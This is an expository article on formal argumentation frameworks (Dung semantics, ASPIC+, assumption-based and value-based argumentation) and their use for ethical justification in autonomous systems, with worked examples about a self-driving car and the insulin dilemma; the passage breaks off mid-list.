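# Formal argumentation for ethical justification and social reasoning in autonomous systems

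## What a formal argument is and when it counts as accepted

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that represents reasoning as arguments for and against conclusions. A model specifies which arguments attack which, and exact rules then determine which arguments are accepted. The philosopher John Pollock and the computer scientist Ronald Loui started the approach in 1987 as a way to reason with incomplete or contradictory information, and others have since applied it to law, medicine and negotiation between software agents. Machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral principles to act on, can use it to state why an action was right and to reason about conflicting norms.

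### Where classical logic fails

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a van stopped on a road where the lane marking forbids changing lanes. With nothing approaching, the car crosses the marking and passes the van, and its passenger asks why that was right. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, gives this manoeuvre as an example of driving that is illegal but socially acceptable, and concludes that legal rules should guide a car's behaviour without fully governing it. Engineers face this problem too, and *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) discusses scenarios in which safety is in tension with the rules of the road.

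One way to program an answer is to write the car's rules and facts as sentences of classical logic and derive the verdict. Suppose the car has two rules: if the marking forbids changing lanes, the car may not cross; if a stopped van blocks the lane and the road is clear, the car may cross. Both conditions hold, so the car derives both that it may cross and that it may not. From this contradiction, classical logic can derive any sentence, for example that the car may drive on the pavement. Since the car may cross, it is true that it may cross or may drive on the pavement. But it may not cross, so it may drive on the pavement.

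Writing exceptions into the rule, so that the car may not cross unless a stopped van blocks the lane and the road is clear, does not solve the problem, because there are too many exceptions to list. Under the Dutch regulations that Prakken examines, a police officer's instructions take priority over signs and rules, and temporary signs take priority over permanent ones. A general ban on endangering or impeding traffic is also an implicit exception to all the specific rules, and nobody can list in advance every situation it covers. Driving cautiously does not avoid the problem, because a slow car can impede traffic. Google had capped its cars at 25 miles per hour in 35-mile-per-hour zones for safety, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 with a long queue behind it. Even a complete list of exceptions would not help much, because the car would have to prove every one of them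 absent before it could conclude anything.

This is due to a property of classical logic called monotonicity, which means that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Prakken's course reader, *Computational Argumentation* (2025), uses a moral dispute to show why ordinary reasoning does not work this way. One person holds that newspapers may not publish a politician's health details without consent. The other accepts that principle, but points out that the politician is a cabinet minister whose illness might affect her work, and that newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. The first person replies that the illness is unlikely to affect her work and that privacy has priority in such a case. The ban on publishing is warranted at first, then undecided, then warranted again, though nobody has withdrawn a premise. In classical logic, the second speaker's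 move makes no sense. Prakken grants that it is sometimes better to say the second speaker has quietly changed the meaning of the privacy principle, but he replies that people seldom have rules with an exhaustive list of exceptions. They apply a rule of thumb until evidence to the contrary turns up.

Not every machine needs to reason like this. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes implicit ethical agents from explicit ones. Designers build ethical considerations into implicit agents, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. A car with a fixed ban on crossing the line is an implicit agent, while one that can weigh the ban against the need to pass the stopped van is explicit, at least in a small way.

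Moor would test such an agent by asking it for justifications, because people disagree too much about the right verdicts for a comparison of verdicts to prove much. Prakken sees less need for this. He argues that a car on the road faces no adversary, that its main task is to behave lawfully, and that if a case reaches court, a log file of its internal actions may be enough. That seems right for a court that wants to know what went on inside the car. But the passenger behind the van asked whether the reasons for crossing were good ones, which can't be settled by a log.

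### Arguments and attacks

The standard theory of which arguments are accepted comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung takes as his principle an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and formalizes it by ignoring everything about an argument, including its content, except which arguments it attacks and which attack it. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a subset of AR × AR. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

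Let S be a set of arguments from such a framework. Then:

- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung's phrase is that A is acceptable with respect to S.)
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a *complete extension* if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
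- S is the *grounded extension* if it is the smallest complete extension.
- S is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

The grounded extension can also be built in steps. Dung defines a function F that maps a set of arguments S to the set of all arguments S defends. Applied to the empty set, F returns the arguments that nothing attacks. Applied to those, it returns them again together with whatever they defend, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The result is the grounded extension, which is the least fixed point of F. Each round adds only arguments defended by the set already built, so an argument can't be included solely because it counterattacks its attackers.

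Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, possibly empty, and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. For example, a framework whose only argument attacks itself has no stable extension, because its only admissible set is the empty set, which attacks nothing. Many researchers at the time took the lack of a stable extension as a sign of an error in the knowledge base. Dung replied with a matchmaking problem in which any two people may marry and three of them form a love triangle, each preferring the next. Whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the third, who is single. The formal description has no stable extension because no stable arrangement exists for the three people, not because the knowledge base contains an error.

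A framework can have several extensions under the same semantics, and an argument may belong to some but not others. The argument is *sceptically accepted* under that semantics if it belongs to every extension, and *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, use "credulously" more narrowly, for arguments that belong to some extensions but not all.

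### Three frameworks computed by hand

The usual test case is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Let Q be the argument that Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and R the argument that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. Q and R attack each other.

The four sets to check are the empty set, {Q}, {R} and {Q, R}. {Q, R} is not conflict-free, because Q and R attack each other. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend. It is also complete, because Q and R each have an attacker that it does not attack, so it defends neither. {Q} is admissible because Q attacks R, its only attacker. It is complete because it does not defend R, preferred because the only larger set, {Q, R}, is not conflict-free, and stable because it attacks R, the only argument outside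 it. {R} is admissible, complete, preferred and stable for the same reasons. The grounded extension is the smallest of the three complete extensions, which is the empty set. Under preferred semantics, both arguments are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted.

A historian who gets an empty result can suspend judgement because the evidence is balanced, but if a car behind a van leaves the question open, it stays there. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the general problem in *Value-based Argumentation*. In a dilemma, grounded semantics allows neither option, while preferred semantics allows either but gives no reason to choose between them. Their remedy is to let an audience's ordering of values decide which attacks succeed.

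The chain is a different shape. Take these three arguments about the car:

- A: the car must stay in its lane, because the marking forbids changing lanes.
- B: the marking does not bind here, because a police officer is waving the car on.
- C: the yellow jacket is no evidence of a police officer, because these are roadworks and everyone here wears one.

C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the first application of F yields {C}. The second yields {A, C}, because the only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B. The third adds nothing, so {A, C} is the grounded extension. It is also stable, because it attacks B, the only argument outside it. ∅ and {C} are admissible but not complete, because each defends an argument it does not contain. {A} is not admissible, because A does not attack B.

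A is rejected when the framework contains only A and B, but it is accepted again once C is added, even though C has nothing to do with lane markings. This is called reinstatement. It also shows how a framework can be nonmonotonic. New information never removes an argument, but it can change which arguments are accepted by adding attackers or by adding arguments that attack those attackers.

Dung calls a framework like this chain well-founded, meaning that no infinite sequence of attacks leads back from any of its arguments. He proved that every well-founded framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. So in a finite framework, the choice of semantics can matter only if some arguments attack each other in a circle.

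The choice can matter a good deal when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose the car's camera has detected something ahead. P is the argument that it is a pedestrian, and Y is the argument that it is a cyclist. P and Y attack each other, and both attack E, the argument that the lane is empty. E attacks K, the argument that the car should brake.

| Framework | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
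|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon diamond | ∅, {Q}, {R} | ∅ | {Q}, {R} | {Q}, {R} |
| Chain | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| Object ahead | ∅, {P, K}, {Y, K} | ∅ | {P, K}, {Y, K} | {P, K}, {Y, K} |

K belongs to both preferred extensions, so sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics supports braking whether the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Grounded semantics gives no answer because it accepts neither P nor Y while the conflict between them is unresolved. Dung notes that the two approaches can differ in this way. The grounded extension is the cautious choice for beliefs, but a car that relied on it here would not brake.

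These calculations don't assess the merits of the arguments. Prakken's course reader explains that semantics of this kind deal with whether a reasoner is justified in accepting a claim, not whether the claim is true. Toni (2014), in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, gives an example where the accepted decision may not be ethical. You are out walking with friends, and one of them offers everybody a piece of lasagna. You think of grabbing it because it looks delicious. The objection is that you probably have no fork and your hands are dirty, so you should let the others have it. The reply is that the others don't matter and there may be a fork after all. These arguments form the same chain as before, so grabbing the lasagna wins. Toni calls the decision "dialectically (although possibly not ethically) justified". The moral objection to greed can change the result only if someone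 enters it as an argument. Acceptance always depends on which objections have been entered, so a machine whose designers forgot one will pass the test too easily.

### Inside an argument

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given, so anyone building a machine needs a way to construct them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes one. To specify a system in ASPIC+, the user supplies a formal language with negation, a set of premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions are true, as in "if Married, then not Bachelor". A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, only creates a presumption, as in "if Bird, then Flies". Premises are either axioms, which are beyond dispute, or ordinary premises, which can be disputed. An argument is a tree with premises at the leaves and a rule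 applied at every step up to the conclusion.

Given this structure, an argument can go wrong in three places, and there is a kind of attack for each.

- To *undermine* an argument is to conclude the negation of one of its ordinary premises. The jacket is not yellow at all; the street lamp makes it look so.
- To *rebut* an argument is to conclude the negation of something it derived by a defeasible rule. The person is not an officer, because the badge has a contractor's name on it.
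- To *undercut* an argument is to conclude that one of its defeasible rules does not apply in this case. The person may or may not be an officer, but at roadworks a yellow jacket is no reason to think so.

Undercutting, an idea of Pollock's, differs from rebutting in that it removes the support for a conclusion without denying the conclusion. Strict steps cannot be undercut or rebutted. If the premises of a valid deduction are true, its conclusion must be true, so a person who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with something earlier in the argument.

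To make undercutting possible ASPIC+ gives defeasible rules names, so that other arguments can refer to them. Here is the chain about the car, with *officer* short for "an officer is waving the car on" and the premises *marking*, *jacket* and *roadworks* taken as axioms to keep things simple. The rules are:

- d1: marking ⇒ stay
- d2: jacket ⇒ officer
- d3: officer ⇒ ¬d1
- d4: roadworks ⇒ ¬d2

Besides the three premises, which count as arguments for themselves, these rules yield four arguments:

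- A: marking ⇒ stay
- B′: jacket ⇒ officer
- B: jacket ⇒ officer ⇒ ¬d1
- C: roadworks ⇒ ¬d2

B undercuts A because the conclusion of B is that rule d1 does not apply. C undercuts B′, and therefore also B, because B contains B′. Nothing attacks C. The grounded extension contains the three premises together with A and C, so the car must stay in its lane. The premise that the person wears a yellow jacket is still accepted, and only the inference from it is rejected.

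If the badge replaces the roadworks, so that the car has the rule badge ⇒ ¬officer instead of d4, the new argument and B′ rebut each other, since each concludes the opposite of the other by a defeasible rule. This conflict is a Nixon diamond. The grounded extension contains neither argument, so no accepted argument attacks B, and *stay* is not accepted either. Under preferred semantics, *stay* is accepted credulously but not sceptically. To get a firm answer, the car needs a reason to prefer one argument to the other, such as the relative reliability of badges and jackets. ASPIC+ allows such preferences. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part it attacks is strictly stronger than the attacker, while an undercut succeeds regardless. Modgil and Prakken reserve the word "defeat" for attacks that succeed.

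The scheme leaves its user much freedom, and careless choices can produce bad results, such as an extension whose accepted conclusions contradict each other once the strict rules have been applied. Much of the theory of ASPIC+ consists of conditions under which this cannot happen. ASPIC+ shields the conclusions of strict rules from attack partly because consistency could not otherwise be guaranteed.

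Assumption-based argumentation uses fewer components. In Toni's tutorial, a framework consists of a language, a set of rules, a set of sentences called assumptions, and a function that assigns each assumption a *contrary*. An argument is a deduction of a claim from assumptions using the rules, written {assumptions} ⊢ claim. The only way to attack an argument is to derive the contrary of one of its assumptions. The contrary need not be the assumption's logical negation, and the relation need not be symmetric.

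The car's chain needs two assumptions, *a* ("the marking binds here") and *b* ("the jacket is the mark of an officer"). The contrary of *a* is *overruled*, and the contrary of *b* is *roadworks*. The rules are stay ← marking, a and overruled ← jacket, b, with *marking*, *jacket* and *roadworks* as facts. The arguments that matter are:

- {a} ⊢ stay
- {b} ⊢ overruled
- {} ⊢ roadworks

The claim *roadworks* is the contrary of *b*, so the third line attacks the second, and the second attacks the first in the same way. The result is again {a} ⊢ stay. No argument can attack {} ⊢ roadworks, because it rests on no assumption. For the car to be able to reject what its camera reports, the designer has to add an assumption to the rule, so the car will still miss exceptions that nobody thought of.

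Liao and colleagues write the Nixon diamond in this style as a step toward a care robot that can justify its actions. They use one assumption for each side, with the opposite conclusion as its contrary, and report an empty grounded extension. However, their rules also yield arguments for the facts that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Nothing can attack these two arguments, so a full computation includes them in the grounded extension, but it still leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

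One could make all inference deductive by adding a premise such as "things are normal", so that every attack becomes an attack on a premise. Modgil and Prakken discuss this move for classical logic and resist it. They report that some such reconstructions give counterintuitive results, and people do jump to conclusions and then argue about them, which a model of human debate should show. Treating every weak point as an assumption is simpler because there is only one kind of attack, and procedures can work on the assumptions directly and so avoid repeating work that several arguments share. In an example as small as this one, the two approaches give the same results. A machine that has to give its reasons to people probably benefits from distinguishing "your premise is false" from "that does not follow here", because the two objections call for different answers.

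### Obligation, permission and prohibition

So far "must" and "may" have been ordinary words inside the arguments. Deontic logic, the logic of such words, makes their relations exact. Following the traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), take one operator as basic, O *p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", and define the others from it:

- *p* is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: P *p* = ¬O¬*p*
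- *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: F *p* = O¬*p*

F *p* is therefore the exact negation of P *p*, so an argument that the car may cross and an argument that it may not contradict and can rebut each other. The definitions also help avoid a common mistake. A speed limit of 35 forbids driving faster than 35, but it does not follow that every lower speed is permitted. The Google car was driving at 24, within the limit, and the police still considered it in the wrong.

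Obligation behaves much like necessity in other logics, except that something obligatory, unlike something necessary, may fail to happen. What a driver ought to do after breaking a rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which poses a separate problem. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds to classical logic the principle that if *p* is obligatory, and it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, then *q* is obligatory. It also has an axiom that obligations never conflict: O *p* → ¬O¬*p*.

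In this system, the marking makes it obligatory not to cross, and the general ban makes it obligatory not to impede traffic. Suppose it is also obligatory that if traffic is not impeded, the car crosses, since the van is in the way and the car has no other means of not impeding traffic. Then crossing is obligatory by the first principle, and hence not forbidden by the second, but the marking forbids it. Because standard deontic logic contains all of classical logic, it again follows from this contradiction that the car may drive on the pavement. In an argumentation framework, the obligation to cross and the obligation not to cross are conclusions of separate arguments that rebut each other, and no extension contains both arguments.

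## Justifying an action by the values it promotes

When the obligation to cross the lane marking and the obligation not to cross it rebut each other, an audience's ordering of values can settle the conflict. To allow this, the computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon record, with every argument for an action, the value that the action promotes. Their paper *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* applies this method to a dilemma about two diabetics and one supply of insulin. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that serious moral thinking starts from the details of a particular situation and arrives at moral principles afterwards.

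### The scheme and its critical questions

The method builds on a pattern of argument from the philosopher Douglas Walton: an agent has goal G, doing A is sufficient for G, so the agent ought to do A. The conclusion is a presumption, which holds until someone raises a doubt. Walton's pattern leaves out why the agent wants G. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that an agent who discovers another way to achieve G then has no basis for calling it better or worse. Their own scheme adds the missing reason. Applied to the stopped van, it has five lines:

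- In circumstances R (a van blocks the lane and nothing is approaching),
- the car should do A (cross the marking),
- which brings about new circumstances S (the car is beyond the van and back in its lane),
- which realizes goal G (the car no longer holds up the traffic behind it),
- which promotes value V (mobility).

S covers everything the action changes, including incidental effects such as tyre wear. G picks out the changes that matter to the agent, and V is the reason they matter. People can share a goal and still differ over values. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of Trevor and Katie, who both want to be in Paris for a conference. Trevor argues for the plane because it is faster, and Katie for the train because it is more comfortable.

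In the negative form of the scheme, the agent should do A to avoid circumstances S, which would realize some G that demotes V. For example, the car should stay in its lane to avoid meeting a lorry head-on, which would demote safety.

An opponent attacks such an argument by asking one of seventeen critical questions. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) groups these questions by stage of reasoning.

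| Stage | What the questions dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Whether the action has the stated consequences (2), whether these include the goal (3), whether the goal promotes the value (4), whether the circumstances, action, consequences and goal are possible at all (12–15), whether the value is legitimate (16) | Question 3: the car will get past the van but will still hold up traffic, because a second van is parked ahead |
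| Establishing the facts | Whether the circumstances are as described (1), whether the other agents will do their part (17) | Question 17: the van may pull out as the car draws level |
| Choosing the action | Whether there are other ways to the same consequences, goal or value (5–7), whether a side effect demotes this value or another (8, 9), whether the action promotes some other value (10), whether it rules out an action that would promote another value (11) | Question 9: crossing brings the car close to a cyclist, which demotes safety |

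Question 10 is an exception because it challenges the motive without disputing the action. Someone may agree that the car should cross but think the real reason was the passenger's hurry.

### States, joint actions and values

To generate these arguments and objections systematically, Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the situation as a transition system, a diagram of states and of the actions that lead from one to another. They take over a kind that the computer scientists Wooldridge and van der Hoek designed for several agents acting at once, and add values to it. The parts that matter here are:

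- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, with a list of the propositions true in each;
- a set of agents, each with its own actions and its own values;
- joint actions, each consisting of one action by every agent;
- a function τ, where τ(q, j) is the state that results when the agents perform joint action j in state q;
- a function δ, where δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or =, depending on whether moving from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it alone.

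An argument for an action now has an exact form. Agent *i* should play its part in j because τ(q, j) = q′, some proposition *p* is true in q′ but not in q, and δ(q, q′, v) = +. The critical questions can be stated in the same terms. Question 2 is the claim that τ(q, j) ≠ q′, and question 9 is the claim that δ(q, q′, w) = − for some other value w. No agent controls a joint action alone, so question 17 covers the case where *i* plays its part in j but another agent does not, and the resulting joint action leads to a different state.

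### Audiences

Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, describe values as social interests that a person wishes to promote, more abstract than norms, which usually concern specific actions. Two people may agree about every fact and every argument and still choose differently because they rank these interests differently. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, builds this into Dung's theory. A value-based argumentation framework consists of a finite set of arguments, an attack relation in which no argument attacks itself, a set of values, a function *val* that assigns each argument a value, and a set of audiences, each of which orders the values. Then:

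- A *defeats* B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer *val*(B) to *val*(A).

Acceptance is defined as before, except that defeat replaces attack. Statements of fact get the value *truth*, which every audience must rank highest, so that nobody can reject a fact because it is unwelcome.

Bench-Capon's example is the insulin case, which the philosopher Jules Coleman and the legal scholar George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. To save his life he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses hers. Coleman thinks that Hal may do this but must compensate her. His view is a chain of three arguments:

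- A (life): a person may use another's property to save his own life.
- B (property): it is wrong to infringe another's property rights.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so every audience accepts it. C has the same value as B and therefore defeats it, so every audience also accepts A.

Christie objects that Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. He argues that if a poor Hal need not pay, a rich one should not have to either. This objection is a fourth argument, D, which promotes life and attacks C. For an audience that puts life above property, D defeats C, so nothing defeats B, but B's attack on A fails. The audience accepts A, B and D, so Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. For an audience that puts property first, D's attack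 on C fails and C defeats B, so the audience accepts A, C and D. Bench-Capon calls A *objectively acceptable*, because every audience accepts it, and C *subjectively acceptable*, because only some do.

In Dung's original theory, D would defeat C, B would defeat A, and Christie's addition would destroy the defence of Hal it was meant to strengthen. The values prevent this and also allow an audience to accept A together with its attacker, B. The audience can then acknowledge that Hal wronged Carla, even though this was not enough to make his action wrong overall.

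The definition says that an attack by argument A on argument B succeeds when the audience does not prefer *val*(B) to *val*(A). In working out the insulin case, however, Atkinson and Bench-Capon write "≥", so that the attack succeeds when *val*(A) ranks at least as high as *val*(B). These conditions are equivalent if the order is total, meaning that any two values are either tied or ranked one above the other, because the audience then either prefers *val*(B) or ranks *val*(A) at least as high, but not both.

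A partial order may leave some values uncompared. Suppose a care robot has an argument for opening a bathroom door, which promotes safety, and one for leaving it shut, which promotes privacy. The arguments attack each other, and the robot's audience does not compare the two values. Since neither value is preferred, both attacks succeed under the definition, and there are two preferred extensions, one for each action. The definition's wording is safer than the "≥" condition, under which neither attack succeeds and the robot accepts both arguments, even though it cannot both open the door and leave it shut.

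Bench-Capon and Atkinson define audiences as total orders, but when they merge Trevor's ranking with Katie's, the result can be a partial order that leaves his speed and her comfort unranked relative to each other. The wordings still agree in that example, because no argument attacks another whose value is unranked relative to its own.

Bench-Capon also proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value. In any cycle with at least two values, some argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher value. This attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once every cycle is broken, the successful attacks form a well-founded framework, which by Dung's theorem has a single complete extension. The proof assumes that the audience ranks the values strictly. If two values are tied or unranked,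 a pair of arguments that attack each other can still produce two preferred extensions, as in the care robot example.

### The insulin case from four starting points

Bench-Capon's small framework handles poorly the objection that Hal is endangering Carla's life. Argument C answers that a compensated Carla can buy more insulin. But D defeats C for anyone who ranks life above property, so Hal's defence succeeds only if property ranks above life, even though the defence appeals to the value of life. Whether Carla is really in danger depends on the facts, which the later paper models explicitly.

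A state in that model specifies whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Hal has no time to buy insulin, while Carla has time to replace hers if someone pays. The four starting states differ in who has money: neither person in q0, only Carla in q1, only Hal in q2, and both in q3. Hal dies if he does nothing. If he takes Carla's insulin, she dies unless she then buys more or he compensates her. The values are each person's life (LH and LC) and freedom (FH and FC), and a person who runs out of money loses their freedom.

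| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | LH | none |
| A2 | Carla has no money, so Hal should not take it, or she will die | LC | A1 |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she lives and keeps her money | LC, FC | A2, A5 |
| A4 | Carla has money | truth | A2, A6 |
| A5 | Hal should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives and he keeps his money | LC, FH | A2, A3 |
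| A6 | Carla has no money | truth | A4, A5, A13 |
| A7 | Carla should not buy more, or she will have no money left | FC | A5 |
| A8 | Hal has no money, so he cannot compensate her | truth | A3 |
| A9 | Hal has money | truth | A8, A10, A11, A13 |
| A10 | Hal has no money | truth | A9 |
| A11 | Only Carla has money, so Hal should not take the insulin, or she will end up with none | FC | A1 |
| A12 | Hal should take it and not compensate her, or he will have no money left | FH | A3 |
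| A13 | Hal has no money, so he should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives | LC | A2 |

The paper lists A12 as attacking A5, but its calculations require A12 to attack A3, which also fits A12's claim. The attacks on A13 also come from the calculations.

In q2, where only Hal has money, the facts A6 and A9 defeat A4, A5, A8, A10, A11 and A13, and A7 is irrelevant because Carla has nothing to spend. The remaining arguments form a chain in which A12 attacks A3, A3 attacks A2, and A2 attacks A1.

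Suppose first that the audience treats the two people equally and puts life above freedom. A12 appeals to Hal's money and A3 to Carla's life, so A12's attack on A3 fails. A3 then defeats A2, and the audience accepts A1, so Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla.

Now suppose that Hal is selfish and values both his life and his money above Carla's life. A12 defeats A3, so nothing defeats A2, and Hal accepts it even though it is an argument against what he is doing. But A2's attack on A1 fails because A2 appeals to Carla's life and A1 appeals to Hal's, which he ranks higher. Hal therefore takes the insulin and keeps his money, and Carla dies.

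The same procedure gives the results for the other states. Atkinson and Bench-Capon name the orderings as follows.

| Start | Morally correct: LH = LC > FH = FC | Self-interested: LH > LC > FH > FC | Selfish: LH > FH > LC > FC | Noble: LC > LH > FC > FH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: neither has money | leave it | take it | take it | leave it |
| q1: only Carla has | take it | take it | take it | take it |
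| q2: only Hal has | take it and pay | take it and pay | take it | take it and pay |
| q3: both have | take it, paying is optional | take it | take it | take it and pay |

A fifth ordering, *sacrificial*, ranks both of Carla's values above both of Hal's: LC > FC > LH > FH. In q1, a sacrificial Hal dies so that Carla does not have to spend her money.

### Prudence, morality and law

Atkinson and Bench-Capon use these orderings to separate three meanings of "should". What Hal prudentially should do depends only on his own interests, so the selfish ordering determines it. What he morally should do must reflect the interests of everyone affected, so the ordering treats people equally. What he legally should do depends on the law.

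Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does, so he cannot tell q0 from q1, or q2 from q3. An ordering therefore justifies an action only if it supports that action in every state Hal might be in. If the morally correct ordering justifies an action, the action is obligatory. If that ordering justifies no action, an action is permissible when one of three other orderings justifies it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the action *excusable* if the self-interested ordering justifies it, *praiseworthy* if the noble ordering does, and *supererogatory* (beyond what morality normally requires) if the sacrificial ordering does. An action that only the selfish ordering justifies is prudent but not morally permissible.

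If Hal has no money, the equal and noble orderings both support leaving the insulin in q0 and taking it in q1, so neither ordering justifies either action. The self-interested ordering supports taking the insulin in both states, which makes taking it excusable. Requiring Hal to leave it in both states would mean requiring him to prefer Carla's money to his own life.

If Hal has money, taking the insulin is obligatory. The equal ordering requires him to pay in q2 but leaves payment optional in q3, while the self-interested ordering favours paying in q2 but not in q3. Only the noble and sacrificial orderings support paying in both, and only the selfish ordering supports keeping the money in both. Hal can therefore be sure of acting morally only if he pays.

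This also helps with the dispute between Coleman and Christie. Christie is right that Hal's poverty is no reason for him to die, at least if Carla can replace the insulin herself. But a rich Hal may still have to pay. If Carla turns out to be poor, his refusal to pay will kill her, and he can't defend that by ranking life above money.

A law has to treat citizens equally, so a legislator can use only the morally correct ordering. Atkinson and Bench-Capon try four laws:

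- Hal must take the insulin. In q2 Carla dies if he does not pay.
- Hal may take it only if he pays. In q1 he dies, although both could have lived.
- Hal may take it but must pay if he can. Every state ends as well as it could, but in q3 the law favours Carla by deciding who keeps the money.
- Hal must take it and must pay if he can. This works too, but favours Hal in q0 and Carla in q3.

No law in the list is both fair and effective in every state. A legislature might leave the choice to Hal, or it might accept some unfairness in q3 to restrain a selfish Hal in q2. The paper treats this as a political decision about how far to trust citizens.

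The paper also reports two computer simulations. These had to include whether the chemist is open and give health and money three levels each. Otherwise, Hal could simply buy insulin, and Carla could die before using her compensation. The first simulation confirmed the reasoning above. When both had money, neither did anything until Carla's health became critical. Then she bought insulin, and Hal compensated her only if he was noble or sacrificial. The simulated agents used the same arguments and orderings as the paper, so this result confirms the calculations but doesn't show that the reasoning is morally right.

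The second simulation added the State as an agent that could give out insulin and fine Hal for not compensating Carla. If the State valued its citizens' lives above its own resources, everybody survived. But then Carla never bought insulin, even when she could afford it, and Hal compensated her only if he was noble or sacrificial, because her life was no longer in danger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon found that even a selfish Hal would pay if he gave enough weight to the stigma of being fined. These results depend on what each agent expects the others to do, which is the subject of question 17.

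### How much an ordering can decide

The method gives a clear verdict when the conflicting arguments promote values of different rank, as when Hal's life is set against Carla's money. It does worse when the values are tied. In q3 the equal ordering leaves two preferred extensions, one in which Hal pays and one in which Carla does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest breaking a tie in a road traffic example by choosing the option that overrides fewer accepted objections. That does not settle q3, because each option overrides one objection, Hal's about his money if he pays and Carla's about hers if he does not.

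In q0 the two lives rank equally and one person must die, yet under the equal ordering it should be Hal. This result comes from the direction of the attack: A2 attacks A1 and A1 attacks nothing, so a tie goes to A2. In ASPIC+ the two arguments would rebut each other, since one concludes that Hal should take the insulin and the other that he should not. There would then be two preferred extensions, and the choice would be open. That would also fit the paper's description of the legislator, who uses the same ordering and is indifferent between the two deaths. One may still think that Hal should leave the insulin because it belongs to Carla, but ownership is not among the values in this model, so it does not explain the result.

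The number of people affected makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose that Carla's insulin keeps five people alive, all of whom will die if Hal takes it. There are now five arguments like A2. If all the lives rank equally, any one of these arguments defeats A1, and the other four add nothing. If Hal ranks his own life highest, the attacks fail however many there are. A designer could introduce a separate value for saving many lives and rank it above saving one, but comparing two lives with three would then need further values, and the designer would be making the real comparison by choosing them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that they take the common good to be the sum of individual goods, but the evaluation of arguments does not involve any summing.

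Degrees raise the same problem, because δ records only whether a value goes up, goes down or stays the same. Crossing the marking promotes mobility whether it saves a second or an hour. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later survey deals with degrees case by case. In a puzzle about a farmer ferrying his possessions across a river, rowing one of them back demotes progress less than returning to an earlier state does, so they treat the smaller setback as a separate value with its own rank. They also model the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In experiments they cite, about half of the players refuse offers below 30%. To represent this, they give the second player a numerical threshold below which an offer counts as an insult, and the value ordering then determines what an insulted player does.

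The definitions also do not fit the insulin case because the function *val* gives each argument one value, whereas A3 and A5 have two each. In q3, the conflict between them depends on the value they do not share. *Preference-based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* generalizes Bench-Capon's theory to allow arguments with more than one value. The scheme was also originally limited to consequences one step ahead. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge this limit in *Taking the Long View*, which extends the scheme to later consequences. The insulin case already needed at least two steps, because Carla's death comes after Hal has taken the insulin.

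### Ranking whole cases

Verheij (2016), in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, avoids some of these difficulties by ranking complete descriptions of what happens. His formalism stays close to classical logic and probability theory and does not use Dung's frameworks. A *case model* is a finite set of cases with a total order that allows ties. Each case is a consistent sentence, and no two cases can be true together. An argument is a pair of sentences (φ, ψ), with φ for the premises and ψ for the conclusions. Given a case model, the argument is:

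- *coherent* if some case implies both φ and ψ;
- *conclusive* if it is coherent and every case that implies φ also implies ψ;
- *presumptively valid* if some case implies both φ and ψ and ranks at least as high as every case that implies φ.

Verheij illustrates this with a car that has three cases, ranked from highest to lowest:

1. The car drives on.
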